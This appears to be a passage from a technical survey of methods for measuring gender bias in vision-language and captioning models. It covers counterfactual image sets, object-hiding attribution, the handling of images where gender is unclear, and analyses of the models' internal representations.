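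Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, object that PAIRS is too small for firm conclusions, so they built a larger test with 5,924 pairs of images covering 177 occupations. For each pair, an image generator made a picture of a worker, and InstructPix2Pix changed the worker's gender. Each question offers two similar occupations, one mostly male and one mostly female in US labour statistics, such as chief executive and executive secretary. The test has 34,581 pairs of questions.

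The score uses the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. Let $b(m)$ be the average probability of the right answer for pictures of the mostly male occupation when the worker is a man, minus the probability when the worker is a woman. Let $b(f)$ be the same difference, still man minus woman, for pictures of the mostly female occupation. Then

$$B = \frac{b(m) - b(f)}{2}$$

For example, a model might give "chief executive" a probability of 0.80 for a man in an executive's office and 0.60 for a woman in the same office. It might give "executive secretary" 0.50 for a male secretary and 0.70 for a female one. Then $B$ = (0.20 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20, an average shift of 20 percentage points toward the stereotype.

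When only the picture changed and the question said "person", the shift for the model mPLUG-Owl2 averaged 5.8 points in either direction over 486 pairs of occupations and reached 31.5 for one pair. LLaMA-Adapter-v2 averaged only 0.4 points, but it chose the right occupation just 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged a low 1.6 points, but its accuracy changed by almost 96 points when the two options swapped places. The person's gender can't have much effect on a model that hardly uses the picture, so a low bias score needs to be read together with accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have stronger biases.

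Most matched sets show one person, so they miss a problem that Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues (2024), in *GABInsight*, call gender-activity binding. They used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make about 5,500 pictures of activities associated with one gender. Some pictures show one person doing the activity, and others show a man and a woman with only one of them doing it. Twelve image-text matching models, including CLIP, chose between two captions, such as one in which a man is repairing something while a woman is in the scene and one with the roles reversed.

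With one person in the picture, average accuracy was about 80% whichever gender did the activity. With two people, accuracy was about 13 points lower when the person doing the activity was of the less expected gender. Adding a second person of the expected gender to a picture of someone of the less expected gender doing the activity lowered accuracy by about 33 points. When the models had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption, they did little better than guessing.

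The same mistake can appear in a caption that describes a man repairing the motorcycle while a woman watches, when the woman is repairing it and the man is watching. A count of gender words would miss this because both words are correct. Abdollahi and colleagues' pictures don't come in matched pairs, so other differences between the pictures could explain some of the difference in accuracy. Their models also only match captions to pictures, so the results don't show how often a captioning model would swap the roles.

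*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2. The researchers used a Google image editor to change only the face in 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two genders.

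In one task, the models compared two of these pictures and chose the person who earned more, was better educated or would feel safer to approach. With the same faces, the choices favoured men for income and women for safety. For education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to favour men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed. None of the tasks involves captioning, so the study can't show whether these gender effects extend to the models' captions.

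### Whether anything else changes with gender

A matched comparison is less reliable when the images differ in more than the person's gender. Image generators have learned their own stereotypes, which can appear in clothing and background. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) shows examples from SocialCounterfactuals in which the word "tattoo" led to a shirtless man and "old" led to a black-and-white picture. If a generator draws the female mechanic in cleaner overalls than the male one, a caption that mentions her clean overalls is accurate, but the comparison counts it as a difference in how the captioning model treats women.

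Generated pictures can also hide bias. Sirotkin and colleagues had a version of CLIP classify people's gender in real photographs from Google Conceptual Captions and in SocialCounterfactuals:

| Pictures | Accuracy on men (%) | Accuracy on women (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.39 | 92.82 | 14.43 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 99.46 | 99.92 | 0.46 |
| Real photographs with only the skin regenerated | 92.25 | 97.22 | 4.97 |

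They conclude that SocialCounterfactuals greatly underestimates the model's bias. Filtering probably explains much of the difference, because the dataset's creators used CLIP to select sets in which the attributes were easy to recognise. A captioning model would probably also make few gender errors on such pictures. The real photographs aren't a perfect standard either, because the men in them may be smaller or more often hidden than the women.

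As a remedy, Sirotkin and colleagues regenerated only visible skin, such as the face and hands, and kept the hair, clothes and background (last row of the table). The resulting difference was closer to that for real photographs, but still only about a third as large. The generator can still add make-up to women or beards to men, and it gives everyone in a group the same gender. The method also depends on COCO, because the programs that find people and skin were trained on COCO images.

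Editing can leave traces that affect a model's answer. If every picture of a woman were an edited picture of a man, the effects of editing and gender would be impossible to separate. Smith and colleagues avoid this by editing both pictures in each pair. Xiao and colleagues edit only one, changing some men to women and some women to men. If editing lowers the probability of the right answer equally in both directions, the effect cancels when the two are averaged. Chen and colleagues repeated one of their tasks with other editors and found similar patterns. They also report that neither expressions changed by the editor nor mismatches between an edited face and an unedited body explained their results.

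The scenes may also be unrealistic. Sirotkin and colleagues used FID, a standard distance measure, to compare several image sets with real photographs. SocialCounterfactuals scored 54.86 and Sirotkin and colleagues' own images scored 17.02, where a lower score means closer to real photographs. SocialCounterfactuals still got a higher aesthetic score than the real photographs, so a high aesthetic score doesn't show that images are realistic. Howard and colleagues respond with the PATA check, which supports some of their findings on race but doesn't settle the question for gender or for captions.

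Starting from real photographs answers the objection more fully, but limits the number of scenes. Chen and colleagues' set has 480 pictures but only 48 scenes, eight for each occupation. SocialCounterfactuals has far more pictures, but they all show occupations, so they can't replace COCO's pictures of surfers and skateboarders.

### Changing gender and nothing else

There is also a philosophical objection, which Howard and colleagues cite. Kohler-Hausmann (2018) and Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) doubt that a counterfactual can isolate a social category such as race or gender. A person's gender affects their upbringing, opportunities and experiences, so no version of the same life differs only in gender. The question of how an employer would have treated a woman "had she been a man, with everything else the same" may therefore have no clear meaning.

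Howard and colleagues agree that this argument holds for people but reply that it doesn't apply to their study, because they change pictures. A generated mechanic has no upbringing that would have to change too. The reply is convincing on this narrow point, since anyone can compare two image files and see which parts differ.

The aim of changing only a person's gender doesn't settle which parts of the picture should change. People judge gender from hair, clothes, make-up and posture as well as faces. Chen and colleagues change the face and allow small changes to hair or accessories only where the result would otherwise look implausible. Smith and colleagues let the image editor change anything inside the box around the person, and they warn that it may add pink clothes or beards. In SocialCounterfactuals, the background can change as well.

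Image sets that change only the person's face measure something different from sets that also change hair and clothes. A captioning model might write "posing" because of long hair and a fitted jacket, not a woman's face. A test that changes only the face would then show no difference, although the model would still describe many real women as posing when they are working. A test that also changes hair and clothes could detect the bias, but some captions would differ only because the clothes do.

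## Hiding an object to see whether the caption's gender words change

Hide and Seek, the method of Tokas and colleagues, hides one object in an image and keeps the person, whereas matched image sets keep the scene and change the person. If hiding a motorcycle lowers a captioning model's confidence in the word "man", the motorcycle was helping to produce that word. This is a form of concept attribution, which measures how much a thing that people can name, such as a motorcycle or a smile, contributes to a model's output.

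In earlier studies, Nair and colleagues also hid the people in images to test DBAC, and the LIC team hid objects. Both relied on COCO's annotations to find what they hid. Hide and Seek finds the object with an image-text model, so it can run on unlabelled photographs.

### Finding the object

For one object, such as a tie, the procedure has six steps:

1. Put the object's name into a few short phrases, such as "a photo of a tie", and average their embeddings. Tokas and colleagues use the image-text model SigLIP.
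2. Correct the result. Texts and images occupy different regions of SigLIP's vector space, so subtract the average embedding of many unrelated words. Then adjust the vectors of all the objects on the list until they are at right angles to one another, so that similar objects don't share a direction.
3. From a collection of photographs, take the 50 whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the object's vector.
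4. Cut each photograph into square patches and compare every patch with the object's vector. Select the patches whose similarity exceeds $\tau = \mu + 1.5\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the patch similarities. This picks out about 7% of the patches.
5. Hide these patches. There are seven ways to do so: blur, black, white, a neutral colour, random noise, blurred noise, or a switch to the opposite hue. For each photograph, keep the one that moves the image's embedding most nearly along the object's vector.
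6. Have the captioning model describe the original photograph and the altered one.

The threshold in step 4 is relative, so the method hides about 7% of the patches whether the object is large, small or absent. In a typical COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, that is about 21,500 pixels, far more than most ties cover, so the hidden area may include the collar, the shirt or part of the face.

### The gender-word balance

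The comparison uses the probabilities that the captioning model gives to the words it writes. Let $M$ be a list of 14 masculine words, including "man", "boy" and "his", and $F$ the matching list of feminine words. For a caption of image $x$, the gender-word balance is

$$B(x) = \sum_{w \in M} p(w) - \sum_{w \in F} p(w)$$

where each sum runs over the listed words that appear in the caption. Tokas and colleagues call this a "gender score", but it is unrelated to Sabir and Padró's Gender Score. The lists leave out "guy", "boys" and "girls".

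If $\tilde{x}_i$ is photograph $x_i$ with the object hidden, the change for that photograph is $\Delta_i = B(x_i) - B(\tilde{x}_i)$. A positive value means that the object made the caption more masculine. The score for object $c$ is the average change over its $K$ photographs, divided by the standard deviation $s_c$ of those changes:

$$A(c) = \frac{1}{s_c} \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i$$

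For example, a photograph might show someone in a tie speaking into a microphone. SigLIP's encoder divides it into 196 patches. If their similarities to "tie" have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold is 0.11, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In this example, 14 patches around the person's chest exceed the threshold, and the method blurs them because blurring works best.

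For the original image, the captioning model writes "A man in a tie speaking into a microphone" and gives "man" a probability of 0.92. For the blurred version, it writes "A man speaking into a microphone" and gives "man" a probability of 0.74. The balance falls by 0.18, from 0.92 to 0.74, even though "man" appears in both captions. If the second caption had instead used "woman", with a probability of 0.55, the balance would be −0.55 and the change 1.47.

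If the average change for ties over all 50 photographs is 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.30, ties score 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. A backpack with an average change of only 0.04 but a standard deviation of 0.05 would score 0.80 and rank higher. Tokas and colleagues divide by the standard deviation to lower the scores of objects that SigLIP represents poorly or that the collection lacks. The division also lowers the scores of objects that have a strong effect in only a few photographs, such as a tie that matters only when the person's face is turned away.

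Because the balance is a sum, it also depends on how many gendered words a caption contains. If the model writes "A man adjusting his tie" and assigns probabilities of 0.92 to "man" and 0.95 to "his", the balance is 1.87. If hiding the tie changes the caption to "A man speaking into a microphone" and the probability of "man" stays at 0.92, the balance falls by 0.95 only because the pronoun is gone. Captions about ties often include phrases like "his tie", so this could raise the score for ties in particular. Averaging the probabilities within each caption, or counting only the first gendered word, would avoid the problem.

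Tokas and colleagues ignore captions with no gendered word, so if hiding the tie changes "man" to "person", the photograph is not counted, even though the tie affected the gender word. For models that rarely mention gender, few photographs may remain. Phi-3.5 used a gendered word in only 21% of its COCO captions in Xiang and colleagues' test, which would leave about 10 photographs out of 50.

### Ten captioning models and 79 objects

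Tokas and colleagues applied the method to ten captioning models, from the older FC and Att2In to LLaVA, BakLLaVA and GPT-4o. The objects were COCO's 80 categories without "person". For each model, they listed the 20 objects with the highest positive scores and the 20 with the most negative ones, then counted how often each object appeared across the ten lists:

| Most masculine | Models | Most feminine | Models |
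|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 9 | Cake | 7 |
| Toaster | 8 | Hair dryer | 6 |
| Backpack | 7 | Teddy bear | 6 |
| Sandwich | 7 | Carrot | 6 |
| Bottle | 6 | Umbrella | 6 |

Each list contains a quarter of all the objects, so some would recur by chance. If every model's ranking were random, between one and two of the 79 objects would, on average, appear in at least six of the masculine lists, and as many in the feminine lists. The results for carrots, umbrellas and bottles are therefore weak on their own. An object would appear in nine lists by chance in only about one in 400 such experiments, so the result for ties needs another explanation.

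Bias could explain why the ten models' scores agree, but so could hiding the same patches of the same photographs from every model. If the patches chosen for "hair dryer" cover long hair, every model loses the same direct evidence of gender and the scores will agree. The right-angle adjustment in step 2 doesn't prevent this, because it separates the 79 objects only from one another, and the list doesn't include "man" or "woman".

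Toasters are a likely case of this error. They are among COCO's rarest objects, and the test images may well include fewer than 50 with a toaster. The method would then fill the set with other photographs and hide whatever in them looks most like a toaster. Tang and colleagues had dropped 17 of the 80 categories from their counts of objects by gender because those categories were too rare. The masculine result for toasters is also surprising because captioning models often associate kitchens with women, and Tokas and colleagues don't explain it. They recommend inspecting the retrieved images by hand, and checking these 50 photographs and their hidden patches would be quick.

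BakLLaVA was the only model without a masculine score for ties, and its score was close to zero. For cakes, LLaVA, BakLLaVA and GPT-4o had masculine scores, while the other seven models had feminine ones. Neither LLaVA nor BakLLaVA was trained on COCO's captions, so the association of cakes with women may come partly from those captions. But Florence wasn't trained on them either, and its score was feminine.

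### Agreement with other measures

Tokas and colleagues say that two earlier studies show similar trends, but the match is loose. Nair and colleagues give one set of scores per captioning model and none for ties or cakes. Tang and colleagues show a model calling a woman a man because of a tie, but only in one photograph. An appendix to *Hide and Seek* also refers to correlations between the paper's scores and independent bias measures, across the ten models and 79 objects, but the paper doesn't report the correlations or name the measures. Nine of the ten models have published DBAC scores, so at least a comparison by model would have been possible.

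The numerical validation was done on image classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels and don't write captions. Tokas and colleagues trained three classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and on COCO-Stuff, which adds labels to COCO photographs. To get reference values, they painted over each concept's outlined area in black in 100 images and averaged the change in the classifier's output. People drew the outlines for CelebA, and software drew them for COCO-Stuff.

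They then compared the two sets of scores by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the concepts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated:

| Images | ResNet-18 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (26 concepts, 2 classes) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| COCO-Stuff (103 concepts, 20 classes) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Older concept attribution methods had lower correlations in all six cases. But the COCO-Stuff row is the relevant one for captions of everyday scenes, and its correlations are low. A correlation of 0.34 means one ranking accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. An object's exact place in a captioning model's ranking therefore means little, although a pattern across many objects may still be real.

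The reference values also come from hiding things, so agreement with them mainly shows that SigLIP found roughly the right patches, not that hiding is a good way to measure what a model relies on. To address this objection, Tokas and colleagues added a coloured block to a growing share of the training images, with one colour for each class, so that a classifier could increasingly ignore the rest of the picture. Hide and Seek's scores for the real concepts shrank as expected. Their average size correlated with the classifier's reliance on real concepts at 0.82 on COCO-Stuff and 0.85 on CelebA. None of the older methods tracked the change consistently on both collections. This is good evidence that the overall size of the scores is meaningful, but it doesn't test whether the scores rank individual objects correctly.

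### The effect of the hidden patch itself

A captioning model may also react to the blurred or blackened area rather than to the missing object. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 classifier mislabeled a photograph of a flatworm as things like "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", whichever parts they blacked out. Across many images, the classifier's answers soon changed even when they removed the least relevant parts first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the answers had little to do with its content.

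A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of separate patches, did much better when Jain and colleagues deleted patches from its input instead of painting over them. The LIC team, Hirota and colleagues, did something similar with the captioning model Oscar by removing the numerical features of image regions that overlapped an object by more than half. Both techniques require access to the inside of the model, which Hide and Seek is designed to do without. Choosing among seven ways of hiding an object may help, but some can leave the object recognizable, such as changing a tie to the opposite hue.

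A control would deal with most of this. For each photograph, a researcher could hide the same number of patches at a random place away from the object and subtract the change this causes. If hiding the tie in the example lowers the balance by 0.18 and hiding a piece of wall lowers it by 0.05, only 0.13 of the drop is due to the tie. Tokas and colleagues report no such control for their captioning test.

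Ordinary changes to a picture can shift a bias score. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, 2025) asked vision-language models neutral questions, such as whether the person shown is selfish, and measured how much more often the models answered "yes" for men than for women. They then blacked out 10% of the objects in each image. On COCO images, this changed the difference between men and women by 31% for LLaVA-OneVision and 20% for Qwen2-VL. Strong changes in brightness shifted it by only 8% and 3%, which suggests that not every alteration has a large effect. However, the models were answering questions rather than writing captions, and changing the brightness is a different kind of alteration from blacking out objects.

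### Which parts of COCO the method replaces

The calculation uses no gender labels, object labels or reference captions. SigLIP replaces the object labels, and the original photograph serves as the baseline for the altered one. The method needs no gender labels because it doesn't measure whether "man" was correct. A captioning model that confidently called everyone a man, with or without a tie, would score near zero on every object. Hide and Seek can therefore identify what influences a gender word, but it can't replace a gender error rate.

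The published test still depends on COCO. It takes its object names from COCO and uses the crowd-labelled subset, which leaves out people of unclear gender, whose captions objects should influence most. A hospital could use its own photographs and type in object names such as "stethoscope" or "scrubs", but the scores would depend somewhat on which other names it typed, because step 2 adjusts all the vectors together.

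There is some evidence that the method works with other collections. When Tokas and colleagues explained the CelebA classifiers with faces from two other datasets, the average rank correlation with the reference values fell from 0.62 to 0.57 for one and to 0.46 for the other. The second dataset has tightly cropped faces, so hats and necklaces were often outside the picture. A collection has to contain the objects the researcher wants to test.

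The choice of image-text model matters more. With the best settings for each, four such models gave correlations from 0.20 to 0.33 on COCO-Stuff. Each model also has its own associations. If SigLIP associates ties closely with businessmen, the 50 photographs will mostly show men in suits, and the score will barely reflect images of women who wear ties.

The method requires a captioning model that provides the probabilities of its words, and many commercial services return only the text. Someone using such a service could request many captions for each picture and count the gendered words, but this would cost more. The method also can't measure biases linked to things without a location in the image, because they can't be hidden. Tokas and colleagues give lighting and happiness as examples, and the same is true of an action such as repairing, which depends on how a person, a tool and a machine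 relate to one another.

### Ties, toasters and legitimate cues

If the scores are right and ties do make captions more masculine, this could be bias or a sensible use of evidence. Far more men than women wear ties, so an onlooker who sees someone from behind might reasonably take a tie into account. The onlooker would have little reason to infer the person's gender from a toaster on a nearby counter.

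One way to separate a person's appearance from context is by location in the image. Hendricks and colleagues want the gender word to depend on the person's appearance and not on context, and Tang and colleagues likewise count human appearance as correct evidence and objects such as skateboards and laptops as incorrect. A tie is harder to classify. It usually lies within its wearer's outline, so a heat map centred on it would pass their test for looking at the person. Yet Tang and colleagues describe the model that called a woman a man because of her tie as relying on context.

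Predictive value alone also can't distinguish legitimate gender cues from biased ones. In Hirota and colleagues' benchmark study, a classifier that received only a list of the detected objects predicted the gender label of COCO images with 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A surfboard helps predict gender in COCO because most surfers there are men, but relying on it is a standard example of context-to-gender bias.

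It is more useful to ask how much the object should matter given everything else in the picture. Suppose ties are ten times as common among men as among women. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the person is a man:

| What the rest of the picture suggests | Without the tie | With the tie | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly a man | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| No clear sign of gender | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
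| Almost certainly a woman | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

A large change is reasonable only when the picture shows little else about the person's gender. If hiding the tie greatly lowers a captioning model's confidence in "man" when the face is in full view, the model gives the tie too much weight. An average over 50 photographs mixes these cases together. Hide and Seek also gives a score for each photograph, so a researcher could examine the cases separately, but someone would have to sort the photographs by how clearly they show gender.

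People could also judge the gender of the person in the altered pictures. Hirota and colleagues did this with their own images and found that the changes, including blacked-out objects, didn't affect which gender people saw. If hiding an object changes the captioning model's gender word but not the gender people see, the model depends on that object more than people do. People's answers would almost certainly stay the same if a toaster were hidden, but they might change if the object were a tie on someone with their back to the camera. In that case, the model's changed gender word would only reflect an assumption that people also make.

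Even a reasonable assumption produces an unfair pattern of errors. In the middle row of the table, "man" is the better guess, but a model that always guesses it will be right about nearly all the men while misdescribing every woman in a tie whose gender isn't otherwise visible. Hendricks and colleagues prefer "person" when the gender isn't obvious, which would avoid those errors. Under that standard, the tie would justify a gender word only if it made the person's gender obvious.

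## Images in which the person's gender cannot be seen

A snowboarder photographed from behind, in a helmet and a thick jacket, could be a man or a woman. A caption that uses either word may be correct, but nothing in the picture supports it. A researcher can therefore count the gendered words in captions of such images without knowing anyone's gender.

Two numbers summarise the count. If $m$ of $N$ captions contain a masculine word and $f$ contain a feminine one,

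$$R = \frac{m+f}{N}, \qquad S = \frac{m}{m+f}$$

$R$ is the gender mention rate and $S$ is the masculine share of the guesses. If captions should describe only what is visible, $R$ should be zero on these images. The right target for $S$ is less obvious. Equal treatment would mean 0.5, but if most snowboarders are men, a model that always guesses "man" will be right more often than one that guesses evenly.

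Someone still has to judge when a person's gender isn't visible. For COCO, crowd workers did this by answering "unsure". The human captions can't replace their answers, because caption writers often guessed the gender.

The crowd labels mark the person's gender as unclear in 3,410 of 15,762 images (22%). Most COCO scores, including those of Xiang and colleagues, leave these images out.

Hendricks and colleagues made their own unclear images by painting over the people in COCO photographs with each photograph's average colour. They then compared the numbers of masculine and feminine captions, which they think should be about equal. Equalizer, their debiased model, produced 1.98 masculine captions for each feminine one. Two partial versions of it produced 2.87 and 3.45, and the other models' ratios were higher. But the collection has about three men for each woman, so a model that guessed gender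 at that rate would have a ratio of about 3. The painted area also keeps the person's outline, which can show a skirt or long hair.

### Neutral captions counted as correct

Because most gender error rates count "person" as correct, even a model that is only sometimes neutral can get a misleading score. Suppose that when a model names a gender, it is wrong for 4% of men and 12% of women. Its gender gap is −8 points if it names a gender in every caption, but shrinks to −1.6 points if it does so in only a fifth of them, although its guesses are no more accurate.

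A model can also show a gap in error rates just because it uses "person" more often for one gender than the other. Suppose it names a gender for 80% of the women and 60% of the men, and 10% of those gendered captions are wrong in both groups. Its error rates across all captions are then 8% for women and 6% for men, a gap of −2 points.

One correction is to divide the errors by the number of captions that name a gender. Applied to the 2018 results of Hendricks and colleagues, it gives:

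| Model | Neutral captions, women (%) | Neutral captions, men (%) | Wrong among gendered captions, women (%) | Wrong among gendered captions, men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 19.6 | 20.7 | 42.4 | 5.3 |
| Extra training weight on gender words | 9.6 | 5.2 | 33.0 | 7.4 |
| Equalizer | 29.6 | 36.4 | 18.5 | 7.2 |

Equalizer's improvement on women persists, so writing "person" more often doesn't fully explain it. On men, its ordinary error rate barely changed, but its gendered captions became less accurate.

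This correction favours models that name a gender only in the easiest images. It is safer to report the shares of correct, wrong and neutral captions separately for men and women. Hendricks and colleagues did so, and measured the difference between the two sets of shares with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.121 for the ordinary model and 0.018 for Equalizer. A model that wrote "person" for everyone would score zero, so this measure doesn't penalise needless neutrality either.

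### BioPro's two rates

*BioPro*, a December 2025 paper on reducing gender bias in captions and generated images, measures both kinds of mistake. It calculates the gender mention rate, which it calls the bias rate, separately for COCO's unclear images ($BR_n$) and clear ones ($BR_e$). A good captioning model should have a low $BR_n$ and a high $BR_e$. *BioPro* sets aside half the images for tuning, which leaves about 1,705 unclear and 5,390 clear images for testing.

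LLaVA-1.5 used a gendered word for 36% of the images in which the person's gender was unclear, and the newer LLaVA-NeXT did so for 16%. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 called a skateboarder in a red hat "a young man".

BioPro uses 5,000 pairs of generated pictures from SocialCounterfactuals to find the directions in which the model's internal representations of men and women differ most. It then removes the components in those directions from the model's representation of an image. Images in which the person's gender is clear tend to have larger components in these directions, so BioPro leaves an image unchanged if its component exceeds a threshold.

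To compare methods, the researchers combine the two rates into one score, the composite bias rate:

$$\text{CBR} = \sqrt{BR_n^2 + \left(BR_e - BR_e^{\text{base}}\right)^2}$$

Here $BR_e^{\text{base}}$ is the unmodified model's rate on clear images. Lower scores are better. The results, in per cent, were:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, unclear | LLaVA-1.5, clear | CBR | LLaVA-NeXT, unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, clear | CBR |
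|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 80.3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 72.6 | 15.9 |
| First instruction not to guess | 21.8 | 61.8 | 28.6 | 8.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Second instruction not to guess | 16.3 | 54.9 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 | 72.1 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 | 14.9 |

Telling the model not to guess worked best on the unclear images, but it also removed many gendered words from captions of clear ones. LIBRA, a debiasing method that Hirota and colleagues published in 2023 to reduce both context-to-gender and gender-to-context bias, instead raised LLaVA-NeXT's rate of unsupported gender words from 16% to 69%. This increase would not have shown up in a test set of only clear images.

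BioPro had the lowest composite score for both models, but it had a large drawback that the percentages do not show. With LLaVA-NeXT, the number of gendered captions fell by about 60 on the unclear images and by about 460 on the clear ones, where the person's gender can be seen.

The composite score penalises only increases in neutrality over the unmodified model, so it does not count the 27% of clear images on which LLaVA-NeXT was already neutral. A model that wrote "person" for everyone would have a perfect score of zero before any debiasing. The score is therefore suitable for comparing versions of one model, but not different models.

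A stricter score would replace $BR_e^{\text{base}}$ with 100, which assumes that every clear image should get a gendered word. BioPro would still improve LLaVA-1.5's score, from 41.2 to 38.8, but it would worsen LLaVA-NeXT's, from 31.7 to 38.0. Whether BioPro helps LLaVA-NeXT therefore depends on how often captions should mention gender, and people who rely on captions have different preferences about this.

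Both rates count any gendered word, so on clear images a model that swapped every "man" and "woman" would keep the same rate. On unclear images, the rate doesn't show whether the model guesses male more often than female. Some of the words counted there may be justified, because COCO's "unsure" label refers to the largest person in the image, and a caption may mention a smaller person whose gender is visible.

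### Fifteen occupations and two questions

Marin-Llobet and colleagues' generated pictures cover hairdressers and 14 other occupations, with 60 pictures each. The figures are faceless or hidden, and one person checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. The open request was "Describe what this person is doing", and the forced-choice question was "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

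In response to the open request, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 used a gendered word in one of 2,700 descriptions. LLaVA-1.6 used a gendered word in about 25% of its descriptions, and about 86% of those were masculine. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men. It described only hairdressers and makeup artists as women more often than as men.

The forced-choice question changed the results completely. The table shows how often each model answered "male" for nine of the occupations, alongside the share of women in the US workforce:

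| Occupation | Women in the workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Librarian | 85 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
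| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

Across the 15 occupations, women make up 58% of the workforce on average, but the models guessed "male" for 76% to 88% of the pictures. No model guessed "female" for most of the pictures in any mostly male occupation.

These guesses don't simply follow occupational stereotypes. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues prompted Qwen2-VL to give reasons before guessing a florist's gender, it generated the explanation that flower shops are typically associated with women, but still guessed male.

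The pictures could account for some of the lean toward male. A figure without a face still has shoulders, hands and a build, and the generator may have made these look slightly masculine without the one checker noticing. Asking people the same forced-choice question about the same pictures would show how much of the lean is specific to the models. That share may be small, since Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite psychological research in which people also tend to assume that an unspecified person is male.

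### LALS: gender associations inside the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models' internal representations lean toward the same gender as their answers. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each patch with a vector, called a visual token. The vector changes as it passes through the model's layers. The Latent Association Leaning Score, or LALS, measures whether a token is closer to feminine or masculine words at a given layer.

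The method starts with 21 feminine words, such as "mother" and "actress", and 21 masculine ones. It converts the visual token into the same vector space as the words and finds the $k$ words with the highest cosine similarity, normally 20. For a token $t$ at layer $\ell$,

$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} g_i$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of nearest words and $g_i$ is +1 for a feminine word and −1 for a masculine one. If 14 of the 20 words nearest to a patch of hospital scrubs are feminine and 6 are masculine, the patch scores (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4. The score for the whole image is the average over the 5% of tokens with the largest scores in either direction.

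Several controls suggest that LALS responds to gender. In a kitchen scene, adding a man made the score more masculine and adding a woman made it more feminine, with the strongest patches on the person. Ten images without people had an average score of 0.001. Shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal. Using 10 or 50 nearest words instead of 20 changed the difference between genders by less than 15%.

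LALS was also compared with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors for 200 images of people whose gender was visible. The probe predicted gender with up to 97% accuracy on such images. On the unclear images, its estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with LALS, which means the two measures share about 27% of their variation. The reported significance level implies a sample of only about 30. This result moderately supports LALS, though close agreement was unlikely because the probe learned from faces and bodies that the unclear images don't show.

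For some occupations, including florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, LALS leaned feminine in the middle layers, but the pooled forced-choice answers were mostly "male". The feminine lean fell sharply in the last layers. For firefighters and construction workers, the masculine lean lasted through the final layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the models suppress feminine associations before they answer.

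Much of what LALS detects may be clothing. Pink scrubs more than doubled the feminine lean for nurses compared with blue ones, and a pink hat roughly halved the masculine lean for construction workers. Pink fabric can be close to the word "woman" even if the model hasn't classified the wearer's gender.

Two experiments nevertheless indicate that such associations affect the answer. In Qwen2-VL, removing a gender direction from the visual tokens at a middle layer reduced "female" guesses from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. The rate for firefighters stayed at zero. Each figure comes from 20 images. Adding a feminine direction in three other sets of images raised "female" guesses from about 22% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. These results show that the signal in the middle layers affects the answer, but they don't identify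 which part of the network weakens it later.

### Replacing activations

A September 2026 study also looks inside the models but asks a different question. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, measure which layers change a model's answer when they alter its activations, the numbers a layer passes on. (They are a different team from the two earlier ones led by researchers named Zhao.)

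They took labelled photographs from COCO and FACET and asked a pair of yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it shows a female nurse or a male nurse. One question has the labelled gender and the other has the opposite. While the model processed the second question, they partly replaced one layer's activations with those from the first. If $Y(1, M(1))$ is the model's leaning towards "yes" for the opposite-gender question and $Y(1, M(0))$ is its leaning after the replacement, the layer's effect is

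$$\text{AIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))\right]$$

Dividing this by the total effect of changing the question gives the layer's contribution. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, on FACET, the contribution rose from 33% in the first language layer to 65% in the last, while it stayed at about 35% in the vision layers.

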